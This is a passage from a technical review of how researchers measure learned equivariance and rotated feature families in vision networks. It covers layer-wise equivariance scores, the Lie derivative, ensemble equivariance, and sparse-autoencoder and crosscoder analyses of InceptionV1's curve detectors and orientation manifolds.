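|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 1, 3 | 7 | 3 | 4 |

The output is invariant to the swap, but the responses of both units in the first layer change. The change is predictable, because if the old responses are p and q, the new ones are 2p − 3q and p − 2q for every image. Two members of a feature family would trade responses instead.

This layer is exactly equivariant if g may be any linear map, as in Lenc and Vedaldi's experiments, but not if g may only reorder the units. Testing the output alone would not show whether the layer is equivariant in either sense.

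### Averaging the mismatch over a group

Kvinge and colleagues proposed a family of measures called G-empirical equivariance deviation, where G is the group of transformations:

E(f, G) = (1 / |D||G|) Σₓ Σ_g m( f(gx), g f̂(x) )

Here D is a sample of images and m is a distance chosen to suit the layer. The term f̂(x) averages f over the transformations of x that should not change the output. If the output should be invariant to all of G, f̂(x) is the average output over all the transformed copies of x, and E measures how far the individual outputs scatter around that average. If m is an ordinary distance, E is zero for a perfectly equivariant function.

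They applied the measure at three points in a network. For convolutional layers, they compared each channel's map for the rotated image with the rotated map for the original. For the features just before the classifier, they divided by the typical distance between different images, so features that hardly vary don't automatically score well. For the final class probabilities, they used a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.

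Kvinge and colleagues' main experiment compared ordinary convolutional networks with networks that have equivariance to rotations by multiples of 45° built in. They trained ten of each on randomly rotated handwritten digits, and all twenty classified more than 98% of the test digits correctly. The ordinary networks' final features and probabilities became more invariant during training, but their convolutional layers did not become more equivariant after a small jump at the start of training. Kvinge and colleagues concluded that ordinary networks acquire invariance near the end of the network rather than layer by layer.

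That conclusion covers only a simple kind of equivariance. In an ordinary network, the test compares each channel with itself, so a family of curve detectors would score badly if rotating the image shifted the response from one detector to another. The experiment shows that individual channels did not become equivariant to rotation, but the networks could still have learned rotated copies of the same detector.

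The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. The features of the networks with built-in rotations were more invariant than those of the ordinary networks by Euclidean distance, but less invariant by normalized cosine similarity, which compares directions and ignores lengths.

Networks with random weights had much less invariant features than trained networks, but their class probabilities were more invariant, probably because an untrained network's output barely changes with its input. A low score can therefore mean either that rotation doesn't affect a network's output or that almost no change to the input does.

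### Searching for a matching channel

Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, allowed responses to move between channels. They transformed the image, then searched the whole layer for the channel whose original map, transformed in the same way, matched best:

Equivariance(c, g) = max over c′ of S( f(gx)_c , g f(x)_c′ )

S is the similarity of two maps. The invariance score compares channel c only with itself. Its printed formula omits the step of realigning the maps, but the control experiment makes sense only with that step, because a network of round filters scored as perfectly invariant to rotation even though its maps rotate with the image.

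They claim to improve on earlier measures by using Pearson correlation for S. Cosine similarity depends on the average level of the responses. For example, the maps 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 1, 0 have a cosine similarity of 0. Adding 1 to every value raises it to 0.86, although the peaks are still in different places. Pearson correlation subtracts each map's average first and gives −0.33 in both cases. In a 44-layer network, cosine scores rose and fell with the average activation of the layers (a correlation of 0.63), while Pearson scores hardly did (0.11).

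They used this measure in several experiments:

| What they varied | Network and images | Effect on intermediate layers |
|---|---|---|
| Random crops, or a mixture of random alterations | ResNet-44, CIFAR-10 | More translation equivariance in the middle and late layers |
| Random flips | ResNet-44, CIFAR-10 | No significant change |
| Pasting part of one image into another (CutMix) | ResNet-44, CIFAR-10 | Slightly less translation equivariance in the middle layers |
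| Two, four or eight times as many channels | WideResNet-40, CIFAR-10 | Less translation equivariance |
| Rotated digits in the training set | Seven-layer network, six digit classes | Little change until the last layers |

Wider networks scored lower, which supports the idea that a small network has to represent images economically and benefits from reusing one feature under many transformations. The measure's main weakness makes this result more convincing, because a layer with more channels is more likely to contain a good match by chance, which should have raised the scores of wider networks.

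In early and middle layers, scores were much higher for rotation equivariance than for rotation invariance. Bruintjes and colleagues took this as evidence that networks learn rotated copies in separate channels, which fits the families in InceptionV1. But their interpretation has the same weakness, because taking the maximum over all channels can only raise a score. Some of the gap would therefore appear even without learned copies, and a comparison with shuffled or random channels would show how much.

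### The Lie derivative

Both measures compare an image with a visibly transformed copy. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, instead asked how fast the response starts to go wrong as a transformation begins. Let g_t be a rotation by a small angle t, or a shift by a small distance t. The Lie derivative is

L f(x) = d/dt [ g_t⁻¹ f(g_t x) ] at t = 0.

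We transform the image slightly, compute the response of f, undo the transformation on the response, and measure the derivative of the result with respect to the size of the transformation. If f is equivariant, the transformation and its inverse cancel, so the derivative is zero. The local equivariance error (LEE) is the squared length of this derivative, averaged over images and divided by the number of outputs.

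The Gabor filters of the energy model provide a small example. Suppose t shifts a grating's phase φ.

| Response | Assumed effect of g on the response | Squared Lie derivative |
|---|---|---|
| One filter, A cos φ | None | A² sin² φ |
| Energy, A² | None | 0 |
| Quadrature pair, (A cos φ, A sin φ) | None | A² |
| Quadrature pair, (A cos φ, A sin φ) | Turns the pair by t | 0 |

The last two rows describe the same pair of filters. The pair is exactly equivariant, but the derivative is zero only if we assume the right g.

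An advantage of the Lie derivative is that it obeys a chain rule. If layer h feeds into layer f, then

L(f ∘ h)(x) = (L f)(h(x)) + df · (L h)(x)

where df describes how strongly f reacts to small changes in its input. The error of a whole network is therefore a sum with one term per layer, and each term is that layer's own error after later layers have amplified or weakened it.

Gruver and colleagues split the translation error of several networks this way, using 100 ImageNet photographs. In convolutional networks, much of it came from downsampling and from nonlinear functions such as ReLU. In vision transformers, the largest share came from the initial patch step, and the rest was spread evenly over the other nonlinear layers. For ResNet-50, the breakdown was almost the same for rotation and scaling as for shifts. They blame aliasing, since it affects all these transformations.

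### Transformers, convolution and accuracy

The largest comparison so far is also by Gruver and colleagues, who measured the outputs of 410 pretrained classifiers. More accurate models had clearly lower translation error. At the same accuracy, convolutional networks were no more equivariant than transformers or MLP-Mixers (networks that combine image patches using only fully connected layers). Some transformers were more equivariant than convolutional networks, even though convolution was designed to handle shifts. The results were similar for rotation, shearing and shifts of up to ten pixels.

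Zhang's blur before subsampling lowered the error of a ResNet-50, but larger models, larger training sets and newer training methods lowered error more. One of the newer methods relied heavily on blending images and on CutMix, neither of which has an obvious connection to shifts.

Bruintjes and colleagues found more translation and rotation equivariance in the early and middle layers of their four convolutional networks than in those of their vision transformer and MLP-Mixer. This seems to contradict the earlier result, but the two studies measured different parts of the networks. After its features were averaged over positions, the transformer had the highest rotation score of all six models, and the models with the lowest scores in earlier layers tended to have the highest at the output. A transformer can apparently reach an invariant output without equivariant maps in the layers before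 it, much like the two-pixel network.

The link between equivariance and accuracy is well supported for outputs, but there is little evidence for it in intermediate layers. Bruintjes and colleagues found some correlation between ImageNet accuracy and translation equivariance in early and middle layers, and little for rotation, but they tested only six models. With six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level.

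Neither study shows that equivariance causes higher accuracy. Larger models with better training could gain both independently. When Kvinge and colleagues trained four architectures on overhead images of ships, the networks that started from random weights had more rotation-invariant features than those pretrained on ImageNet, but slightly lower accuracy.

### Why ensembles become equivariant

An ensemble is a set of networks with the same architecture that start from different random weights and whose predictions are averaged. Gerken and Kessel (2024), in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, proved that the average can be equivariant even when no single member is. If f̄ is the average prediction over all possible starting weights, then

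f̄(gx) = g f̄(x)

for every input, including inputs unlike the training data, and at every moment of training.

We can see why with the earlier two-pixel image, if the task is to compute a + b. We train many networks of the form ua + vb and stop before training is complete. One has reached 1.2a + 0.8b. A network with the weights swapped, 0.8a + 1.2b, is just as likely, because the random starting weights are drawn the same way for both pixels and the augmented training set contains both orders of every image.

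| Image | 1.2a + 0.8b | 0.8a + 1.2b | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 1, 3 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 4 |

Swapping the pixels changes both predictions but not their average. The argument does not require the networks to be good at the task.

Gerken and Kessel's proof assumes infinitely wide layers, a finite group of transformations, and training data that include every transformed copy of every image. It applies to the average output of an ensemble with infinitely many members. *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) drops the infinite-width assumption and extends the result to random augmentation, ordinary stochastic training, and continuous groups such as all rotations.

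The two remaining conditions are that the distribution of starting weights is symmetric, as it is with the usual random numbers, and that the architecture does not favour one version of a feature. Square 3 × 3 kernels meet the second condition for quarter turns because they are still square after the rotation. Kernels with a lopsided shape fail it, whatever g is chosen for the hidden layers.

Real ensembles come close to exact invariance. Gerken and Kessel trained networks to predict the energy of a 5 × 5 grid of magnetic spins, which doesn't change after rotating the grid by 90 degrees. On inputs far from the training data, the predictions of single networks varied under rotation by 82% of a typical energy, compared with about 0.8% for large ensembles of wide networks.

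They also trained ensembles on rotated pictures of clothing and tested them on handwritten digits. The table shows how many rotated copies of a digit, on average, received the same label as the original.

| Rotations in the group | Ensemble | Rotations built in |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.85 | 4 |
| 8 | 7.72 | 7.71 |
| 16 | 15.24 | 15.08 |

The built-in network is again exact only for quarter turns. The ensemble's remaining error comes partly from having too few members. Under Gerken and Kessel's bound, halving the tolerated error takes four times as many members.

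*Equivariant Neural Tangent Kernels* (2024) shows that, at infinite width, the average prediction of ordinary networks trained with data augmentation matches that of group convolutional networks. All these theorems concern predictions, so they don't imply that any individual network contains symmetric filters or families of rotated units.

### Layer-by-layer scores from 2026

Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026), in *SEIS*, separate two things that can happen to a layer's maps when the image changes. The information can move to other positions, or it can disappear. For each layer, they look for weighted sums of positions in the original maps (with weights wᵢ) that correlate as strongly as possible with weighted sums in the new maps (with weights vᵢ). If ρᵢ are the r correlations they find, the two scores are

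S_equiv = (1/r) Σ ρᵢ

S_inv = (1/r) Σ ρᵢ |cos(wᵢ, vᵢ)|.

The first measure is high if the new maps can be predicted from the old ones, while the second is high only if the same positions carry the same information in both.

They tested ImageNet classifiers with rotations of up to 15°, shifts of up to 5% of the image and small changes of scale.

| Model | Equivariance, from first to last layer measured | Invariance |
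|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 0.94, falling to 0.51 | 0.14 at the output |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | 0.44, rising to 0.59, then 0.47 | 0.03 to 0.06 throughout |
| MLP-Mixer (B/16) | 0.36, rising to about 0.60 | 0.03, rising to 0.12, then about 0.09 |

Inception-V4, a successor of InceptionV1, behaved like ResNet-101. So convolutional networks seem to move from equivariance towards invariance, as the early circuits suggested, but the change is gradual and far from complete. Some of this change may come from the maps' resolution rather than learning. A shift of 5% moves a pattern by more than five positions on a map 112 positions wide, but by only about a third of a position on a map 7 positions wide.

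In a ResNet-18 trained on small photographs, augmenting the data with random rotations, shifts and rescalings raised both equivariance and invariance. Equivariance in the deeper layers rose from about 0.45 to 0.62, and invariance in the deepest layer rose from 0.28 to 0.41. Both properties settled within the first ten passes through the training data.

The newest study questions the measures themselves. Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, avoid choosing g for the hidden layers by comparing relations between images. They record how similar a layer's responses are for every pair of images, then do the same for the rotated images. Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares the two tables K and K′, after subtracting the average response:

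CKA = ⟨K, K′⟩ / ( ‖K‖ ‖K′‖ )

The numerator multiplies matching entries and adds up the products, and the denominator keeps the result between 0 and 1. If g reorders the units or rotates the space of responses, the similarities don't change and CKA is exactly 1. A lower value rules out that kind of equivariance, but a value of 1 doesn't prove that the layer follows any particular rule.

They compared CKA with a version of LEE on networks that classify or predict from sets of points. In both columns, lower numbers should mean more equivariance.

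| Network | LEE | 1 − CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation built in | 1.00 | 0.000 |
| Ordinary, trained on rotated data | 0.37 | 0.009 |
| Ordinary, trained without rotation | 0.64 | 0.042 |
| Ordinary, untrained | 0.25 | 0.460 |

LEE ranks the exactly equivariant network last because it assumes the wrong g, as in the quadrature example. LEE ranks the untrained network first because that network's output barely changes with its input. Schlesinger and colleagues show that the equivariance score of Lin and colleagues also drops when a rotation mixes channels.

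This criticism matters more for hidden layers, where units that are rotated copies of each other exchange responses, than for the 410 classifiers, whose outputs should stay unchanged.

CKA can be low even when a linear map predicts the new responses perfectly. This happens in the two-pixel network, where CKA is only 0.17 for the three images (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), because the map stretches the space of responses as well as turning it. CKA also fails to detect aliasing. In one test, it missed the damage from careless subsampling, which increased the equivariance error by 62%.

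Schlesinger and colleagues applied this measure to several architectures trained on image recognition, colouring grey photographs, and simulated flow and stress. Augmentation made the last layer more equivariant in most cases, as earlier studies had found with other measures. Colouring was the exception, perhaps because it depends more on texture than on position.

Most of the image classifiers in these 2026 studies were designed between 2015 and 2021. *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (2025) covers more recent models, including DINOv2 and CLIP, by training a small network to predict from two embeddings how the image was transformed. This method tests a model's final representation. Comparable layer-by-layer measurements of the largest current vision models do not seem to exist.

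### Building symmetry in or learning it

The best evidence that networks can learn symmetry from data comes from a task that should favour built-in symmetry. Gruver and colleagues further trained a large pretrained transformer on the rotated handwritten digits that Cohen and Welling had used. It misread 1.14% of the test digits, compared with 2.28% for the original group-convolutional network. It beat several purpose-built networks, but the best network with built-in symmetry misread only 0.68%. The transformer also benefited from pretraining on many other images, so the comparison tests two whole approaches rather than symmetry alone.

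Schlesinger and colleagues point to similar results in biology. AlphaFold 3 and other recent predictors of molecular structure learn much of their symmetry from randomly transformed examples, and networks trained this way can outperform equivariant ones using the same amount of computation.

Learned symmetry is less reliable on unfamiliar data. Gruver and colleagues found that classifiers were less equivariant on test photographs than on training photographs, and less still on medical images. The drop was similar in convolutional networks and transformers, so ordinary convolution did not reduce it. Kvinge and colleagues found that rotation invariance learned from digits partly carried over to other images, and they consider built-in symmetry the safer choice when invariance is critical.

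Group convolutions save weights but not computation, which used to be an argument against building symmetry into networks. *Quick ViTs* (2025) weakens that argument by describing transformers with quarter turns and reflections built into their layers in a way that reduces the computation each layer needs. Trained with the DINOv2 method, a large invariant version matched an ordinary transformer on classification and segmentation with 61% of the computation.

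The saving might have come simply from having fewer connections. To check, the researchers replaced the equivariant first step with an unrestricted one and kept the rest of the architecture. Accuracy fell, although the network could in principle have learned the symmetry. This is probably the strongest recent evidence for building symmetry into networks, because it comes from large models and ordinary photographs rather than small sets of rotated digits.

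The pixel grid can break a symmetry built into a network. *REViT-v2* (2026) tests an untrained transformer with built-in symmetry under rotations and reflections, so the result depends only on the design. With rotations in steps of 45°, errors appear in the first layer and accumulate through later layers, because the rotated pixels fall between the points of the original grid.

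## From single neurons to feature families and curved manifolds, 2024–2026

The 2020 circuits work and most later scores compare single units, which makes sense only if each feature has its own unit. The ten curve detectors in mixed3b leave gaps between some of their preferred orientations. The layer may be unable to represent curves at those angles, or it may represent them through combinations of units that researchers had labelled as something else or could not label.

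### More features than neurons

The Circuits researchers had suspected that a layer can store more features than it has units, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* demonstrated it with tiny ReLU networks that had to store five features in two dimensions. When several features were usually active at once, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles to each other, and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

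To detect a feature, the next layer measures how far the activity points in that feature's direction. In a pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart and the others are 144° apart. An active feature therefore produces a reading of cos 72° = 0.31 for each of its two neighbours and cos 144° = −0.81 for each of the other two features, even when those features are absent. The table labels the features A to E in order around the pentagon.

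| Active features | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| A and C | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

When only A is active, a bias of −0.31 followed by ReLU removes every false reading, but when A and C are both active, B has the highest reading even though it is absent. Superposition therefore suits features that rarely occur together. A curve at one particular angle is a good candidate, since most places in a photograph don't contain one.

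A layer with n units has only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n, so larger layers have much more room for features. However, ReLU acts on each unit separately, which favours one feature per unit. Elhage and colleagues mention curve detectors as units that match a feature cleanly, and say it is very unclear which of their toy results carry over to real networks.

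### Sparse autoencoders on the early layers

A sparse autoencoder applies sparse coding to a layer's list of responses x at one image position, so its features can be combinations of units. An encoder computes how active each feature is, and a decoder adds up the features' directions dᵢ:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + cᵢ)

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ dᵢ

Training adjusts the weights, biases and directions to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

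where λ, like β in sparse coding, sets the strength of the penalty.

Liv Gorton applied this method to InceptionV1's first five layers in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024). The autoencoders had two to eight times as many features as inputs, and each trained on about five billion lists of responses. Gorton sampled ten positions from every ImageNet photograph, favouring those with strong responses because most positions, such as those in backgrounds, produce weak ones.

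Gorton then repeated the Circuits researchers' test with artificial curves. Some features responded much like the known curve detectors. Others responded most strongly at angles where no neuron did, which filled several of the gaps. The layer therefore carries information about curves at those angles.

A feature that fills a gap between curve neurons' preferred angles can also come from those neurons themselves. Suppose two neurons prefer 0° and 72°, and each responds with the cosine of the difference between its preferred angle and the curve's. Their responses add up to 1.31 for a curve at 0° and 1.62 for one at 36°. With a bias of −1.31, an encoder could turn this sum into a feature that responds only to curves between 0° and 72°. Tuning curves alone cannot show whether a feature arises this way or because the layer stores the missing curve across apparently unrelated units.

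Other results are clearer evidence that some units mix features. The Circuits researchers could not categorise unit 44 in conv2d1, but Gorton's autoencoder split it into brightness gradients at several angles, colour contrast and complex Gabor features. In mixed3b, the autoencoder split a boundary detector that responded more strongly to fur on one side into a general boundary feature and a fur-specific one at the same angle.

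Unit 359 in mixed3b responds to curves at two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it into two single-curve features and a third that still responded to both curves. Gorton suspected that the third feature was a mistake and trained two more autoencoders with a larger λ. As λ increased, the third feature's maximum response fell and the single-curve features' maximum responses rose. This is consistent with the third feature being a mistake, although changing λ also changes which descriptions the autoencoder prefers. Gorton presents all these results as examples from an early report, not as a systematic survey.

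The article reports nothing about high-low frequency features. From mixed3a onwards, each layer has parallel branches with kernels of different sizes. Gorton trained the mixed3a autoencoder on the 3 × 3 branch, which contains the high-low frequency detectors, so its training data included their responses. It is not yet known whether the family of fifteen has gaps that other features fill.

Training on single branches saves computation but assumes that each feature stays within one branch. When Gorton later trained an autoencoder on all of mixed3b, no feature belonged entirely to the 5 × 5 branch, and many seemed to spread over several branches. Curve features were among the most concentrated, with up to about 80% of their positive weights in the 5 × 5 branch. The published curve features are still valid, but single-branch autoencoders miss some features that span multiple branches.

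For this reason, Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, trained sparse autoencoders on whole layers. The study found that features are also spread across branches in mixed4a to mixed4e, but it adds no results for the first five layers. In mixed4d, features for parts of animals had roughly 40% to 60% of their weights in the 5 × 5 branch. Bozoukov also describes features in mixed4b for animals facing left and right that feed a feature for animal faces in mixed4c. This resembles the dog-head circuit of 2020, with combinations of units in place of single units. However, it is only one selected example.

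### Group crosscoders

An ordinary autoencoder produces a long list of features, and researchers then have to work out which ones are rotated copies of each other. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, made transformations such as rotation part of the training. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs several sets of responses at once. These sets originally came from different layers or models, but a group crosscoder reconstructs one layer's responses to transformed copies of the same image.

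Gorton used 16 rotations in steps of 22.5°, each with and without a mirror reflection, which makes 32 transformations. The encoder receives mixed3b's responses at one point in the untransformed image. From these, the decoder has to predict the responses at the corresponding point in all 32 versions. Each feature's dictionary entry therefore has 32 blocks, one per transformation, and each block has one number for every unit in the layer.

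The blocks show how a feature's effect on the layer changes as the image rotates. The example below uses only quarter turns, with four curve units and two line units.

| Image turned by | Curve feature's block | Line feature's block |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 90° | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 180° | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 270° | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

For the line, the blocks at 0° and 180° are identical. For the curve, all four blocks differ. A round feature would have four identical blocks. When Gorton compared the blocks of real features, the curves matched themselves only after a 360° rotation, while a line feature also matched after 180°. The training objective doesn't require this, because the decoder can learn each block independently.

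The blocks also reveal which features are copies of each other. Rotating a feature just moves its blocks around a cycle, and a reflection swaps the rotated blocks with the mirrored ones and reverses their order. For two features i and j, Gorton calculated

S(i, j) = max over g of cos(dᵢ, g dⱼ)

where g dⱼ is the second feature's entry after this rearrangement. The score is high if any of the 32 transformations turns one feature into the other.

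On a two-dimensional map based on these scores, the features formed clusters that mostly matched the families the Circuits researchers had grouped by hand. Within a cluster for divots and corners, the features ranged from angular to curved. An ordinary autoencoder's features formed patterns within families, such as curves, but the boundaries between families were much less clear.

Part of that advantage comes from the score, because Gorton compared the ordinary autoencoder's directions without rearranging anything, so two rotated copies could look unrelated. Gorton also compared the maps by eye, without measuring how well the clusters separate. The symmetry of individual features is better evidence, because it follows from the blocks themselves. The article mentions high-low frequency detectors only as an earlier example of a rotated family.

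### How many features a circle needs

A curve can have any orientation, so it isn't obvious how many curve features an autoencoder should find. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, studied this with points on a circle. Four directions are enough to reconstruct every point, but the autoencoders could reduce their total loss slightly by using more, even dozens, each active on a shorter arc.

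The reason is the penalty. On a circle of radius 1 with n evenly spaced directions, a point halfway between two neighboring directions needs equal amounts of both, and the two amounts add up to 1/cos(180°/n).

| Number of directions | Sum of the two amounts |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1.41 |
| 8 | 1.08 |
| 24 | 1.01 |

Using more directions therefore lowers the penalty, even though the circle has only two dimensions. A larger dictionary could produce more curve features without revealing anything new about the network.

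When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, however, as a response does when a curve's contrast varies, the autoencoders stopped improving at about two features per dimension, or four for a circle. Michaud and colleagues consider this case more realistic. A likely reason is the encoder's fixed bias. Four features can represent any point at any intensity, since x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). Features that respond to shorter arcs need a negative bias to stay at zero elsewhere, and a fixed bias suits only one intensity.

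They also trained an autoencoder with 7,680 features on mixed3b. A meaningful fraction of the features pointed in almost the same direction as another feature. These could be neighbouring pieces of a continuous shape, or duplicates, which the penalty does little to prevent.

The distinction can affect how many features a dictionary captures. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, a single common feature that could be subdivided endlessly took up most of a dictionary's 100 million entries, so the dictionary covered only 3 million different features and missed rarer ones. They could not determine whether this happens in real networks.

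In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) distinguish several ways that autoencoder features can represent a manifold. A few features can jointly span the whole shape, or many can each cover a small region, which the researchers call tiling. In practice, autoencoders often produced a mixture with many redundant features, which they call dilution. In synthetic data, autoencoders recovered whole shapes best when they could use about four features at once, and did worse with fewer or more.

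Researchers call such a continuous shape a manifold. Bhalla and colleagues admit that the word is "partly convention" and "partly hope" in this setting. They use it to mean a curved, low-dimensional structure on which a network's responses appear to lie, and leave open whether real responses satisfy the strict mathematical definition.

### One block for all orientations

Fel and colleagues replaced the single directions of a sparse autoencoder with blocks of directions. In the version that they used for InceptionV1, the b directions in a block are at right angles to one another and form the rows of a matrix D_g. The method has four steps:

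1. Multiply the layer's responses x by each block's directions to obtain b coordinates, z_g = γ x D_gᵀ, where γ is one learned number for all blocks.
2. Calculate the length of each block's coordinates, ‖z_g‖.
3. Keep the k blocks with the greatest lengths and set the others to zero.
4. Add up the contributions z_g D_g of the remaining blocks to reconstruct x.

Sparsity now applies to whole blocks, so a feature can use all its coordinates without an extra penalty. The coordinates can also be negative, because a ReLU on each one would restrict the block to one corner of its space, where a full circle wouldn't fit.

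For example, suppose a block has two coordinates, and a curve of strength r at angle θ gives the coordinates (r cos θ, r sin θ).

| Curve | Coordinates | Length | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, at 0° | 2, 0 | 2 | 0° |
| Strong, at 90° | 0, 2 | 2 | 90° |
| Weak, at 90° | 0, 1 | 1 | 90° |
| None | 0, 0 | 0 | – |

The length indicates how strongly a curve is present and is invariant to the curve's rotation. The position within the block gives the curve's orientation and is equivariant. The energy model makes the same split for the phase of a grating but keeps only the length.

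The length also has the advantage of not depending on the choice of axes. Rotating a block's axes together changes the coordinates but not the contribution to x, so no single coordinate has a fixed meaning. Fel and colleagues therefore choose new axes afterwards, ordered by how much the contributions vary along them.

In a test on synthetic data built from sums of lines, circles, spheres and other shapes, the blocks reconstructed 93% to 97% of the variance of each shape. An ordinary sparse autoencoder reconstructed about 53%, and the best possible result was 99%. The test favours blocks because the researchers generated the data from the same assumptions that motivated the method.

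For InceptionV1, each block had 16 dimensions, many more than are needed to represent a circle. One block stayed active for curves at every orientation, whereas neurons and ordinary autoencoder features each covered a narrow range of orientations. As a synthetic curve turned through 360°, the block's contribution to the layer's responses traced a closed loop.

### Fourier modes of orientation

Fel and colleagues then asked how the loop uses its 16 dimensions. Any smooth closed loop m(θ) is a sum of Fourier modes,

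m(θ) = m₀ + Σ (aₙ cos nθ + bₙ sin nθ)

where aₙ and bₙ are fixed vectors. Each mode occupies a plane, in which it goes around n times while the curve turns once. Turning the curve by 360°/n leaves mode n unchanged, because

cos n(θ + 360°/n) = cos(nθ + 360°) = cos nθ

and the same is true of the sine. Only the first mode distinguishes all orientations by itself. The second gives the same value for two curves half a turn apart, and the third for three curves spaced 120° apart.

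The first three modes accounted for about 59%, 18% and 12% of the block's variance, or 89% in total. Together they occupy only six of the 16 dimensions. The table also gives the shares in the network's responses to the curves before the block processes them, and its last column is a control.

| Mode | Unchanged by a turn of | Raw responses | Block | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 360° | 43.6% | 58.9% | 65.6% |
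| 2 | 180° | 25.9% | 18.3% | 0.04% |
| 3 | 120° | 16.8% | 12.0% | 0.04% |
| 4 | 90° | 7.4% | 7.2% | 0.04% |

The control is necessary because enough Fourier modes can add up to any loop, including one distorted by noise. Fel and colleagues kept the first mode of the block's input, replaced everything else with random noise of the same total strength, which made up 56% of the input's variance, and passed the result through the same trained block. The noise spread thinly over hundreds of modes, so the real second and third modes were 470 and 314 times as large as those in the control. An input with only the first mode produced no higher modes.

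This rules out noise and the block itself as sources of the higher modes. The raw responses contain even larger second and third modes, which confirms that they come from the network. But the control does not show whether the network represents orientation with one continuous code or separate detectors, because separate detectors also produce higher modes.

Suppose a detector's response falls linearly from 1 at its preferred angle to 0 at 60° on either side. The first four modes of this tuning curve contain 55%, 31%, 11% and 2% of its variance. A copy of the detector with a different preferred angle has the same shares, because shifting a tuning curve doesn't change the size of its modes. A collection of these detectors, of any size, therefore has the same shares too. Narrower tuning curves have more of their variance in the higher modes.

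ReLU alone can create a second mode. Cos θ has only the first mode, but ReLU(cos θ) = ½ cos θ + ½ |cos θ|, and |cos θ| repeats every 180°. After ReLU, the first mode accounts for 84% of the variance and the second for 15%.

### Which families repeat after half a turn

Fel and colleagues cite the 2020 article on equivariance for the observation that certain families of curve detectors repeat every 180° instead of every 360°. They explain that these neurons read the second mode.

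Olah and colleagues write that some families of rotated features repeat every 180°, but they describe the curve detectors as ten copies spread over a full turn. Gorton found the same 360° cycle using a crosscoder. This fits the geometry of curves, since half a turn changes an arch into a bowl.

The explanation may still be partly right for other units. A line detector that takes its input from curves could ignore the first mode and use the second, because a line can be part of a curve that bends either way. Comparing the detector's incoming weights with the planes of the two modes could test this.

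In the idealized circuit for high-low frequency detectors, rotating a border by 180° changes a detector's score from s to −s. Before ReLU, the family can therefore contain only odd modes, such as the first and third, which also change sign under this rotation. A boundary detector in mixed3b that adds the outputs of two opposite detectors after ReLU receives |s|, which contains only even modes, so ignoring polarity amounts to discarding the odd ones. Fel and colleagues' analysis of InceptionV1 concerns curves, and nobody seems to have measured these modes in the high-low family.

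### Separate detectors or one manifold

Fel and colleagues argue that the many separate curve features are an artifact of sparse autoencoders, not a property of the network. This is convincing for the autoencoder's features, whose number depends on dictionary size and penalty strength, but less so for the ten neurons, which had their narrow tuning curves before anyone trained an autoencoder.

The two descriptions are also compatible. If ten detectors have overlapping tuning curves, their responses trace a closed loop as a curve rotates, and a block can span that loop. The block summarizes what the layer represents better than the neurons do, because it covers all orientations equally, including those between the neurons' preferred orientations. The neurons are a better guide to how the network computes, since ReLU acts on each one separately and the next layer's weights connect to them directly.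 The block isn't necessarily smaller, since it has 16 directions compared with ten neurons, but it may also include information about curves from other units.

The length of the response shows whether the network responds more strongly to some orientations than to others. On an ideal circle, this length is the same at every angle. With ten of the straight-sided detectors described above, spaced 36° apart, it is 1.15 at each preferred angle and 1.00 halfway between neighboring preferred angles. Ten such ripples around the circle would show the influence of separate detectors. Real detectors are unevenly spaced, so their ripples should be uneven too, with the deepest dips in the widest gaps.

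Another test would keep only the block's first three modes, which span six dimensions, and discard the rest of the layer's information about curves. If the circle and evolute detectors in mixed4a responded almost as before, those six dimensions would be sufficient for what the detectors compute. If the responses deteriorated mainly near certain orientations, the details of individual neurons would matter. Researchers could compare this with removing one curve neuron, which should mostly affect responses to curves near its preferred angle.

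Steering tests whether a manifold affects what a network does. Bhalla and colleagues moved a language model's activity along a curved path between the average positions for two days of the week, and its next-word probabilities changed smoothly. Fel and colleagues steered the image generator SDXL within a block for pretzels and obtained a range of pretzels. They do not describe an equivalent experiment on InceptionV1's curves.

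In that experiment, researchers would move the activation vector around a circle within the curve block, keeping its length constant, and record the responses in mixed4a. For comparison, they would also move it in a straight line between points on the circle. The vector's length would then fall to 71% of the original halfway between points 90° apart, and to zero halfway between opposite points, so the curve would seem to disappear instead of turning. Smooth changes in the responses along the circular path would show that later units can use the in-between positions. But ten overlapping detectors would also produce fairly smooth changes, so the most informative measurements would be in the gaps between the neurons' peaks.

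## High and low frequency side by side in mouse visual cortex, 2026

The Circuits researchers could read every weight into a unit and calculate its response to any image. Neuroscientists can't do either with a neuron in a living mouse, and a recording session leaves time for only a few thousand images. Because time is so limited, Ding and colleagues trained a convolutional network to imitate neurons in mouse V1, then used the network to design images for each neuron. Many of the neurons preferred a fine texture in one part of the receptive field and a coarse pattern in the other.

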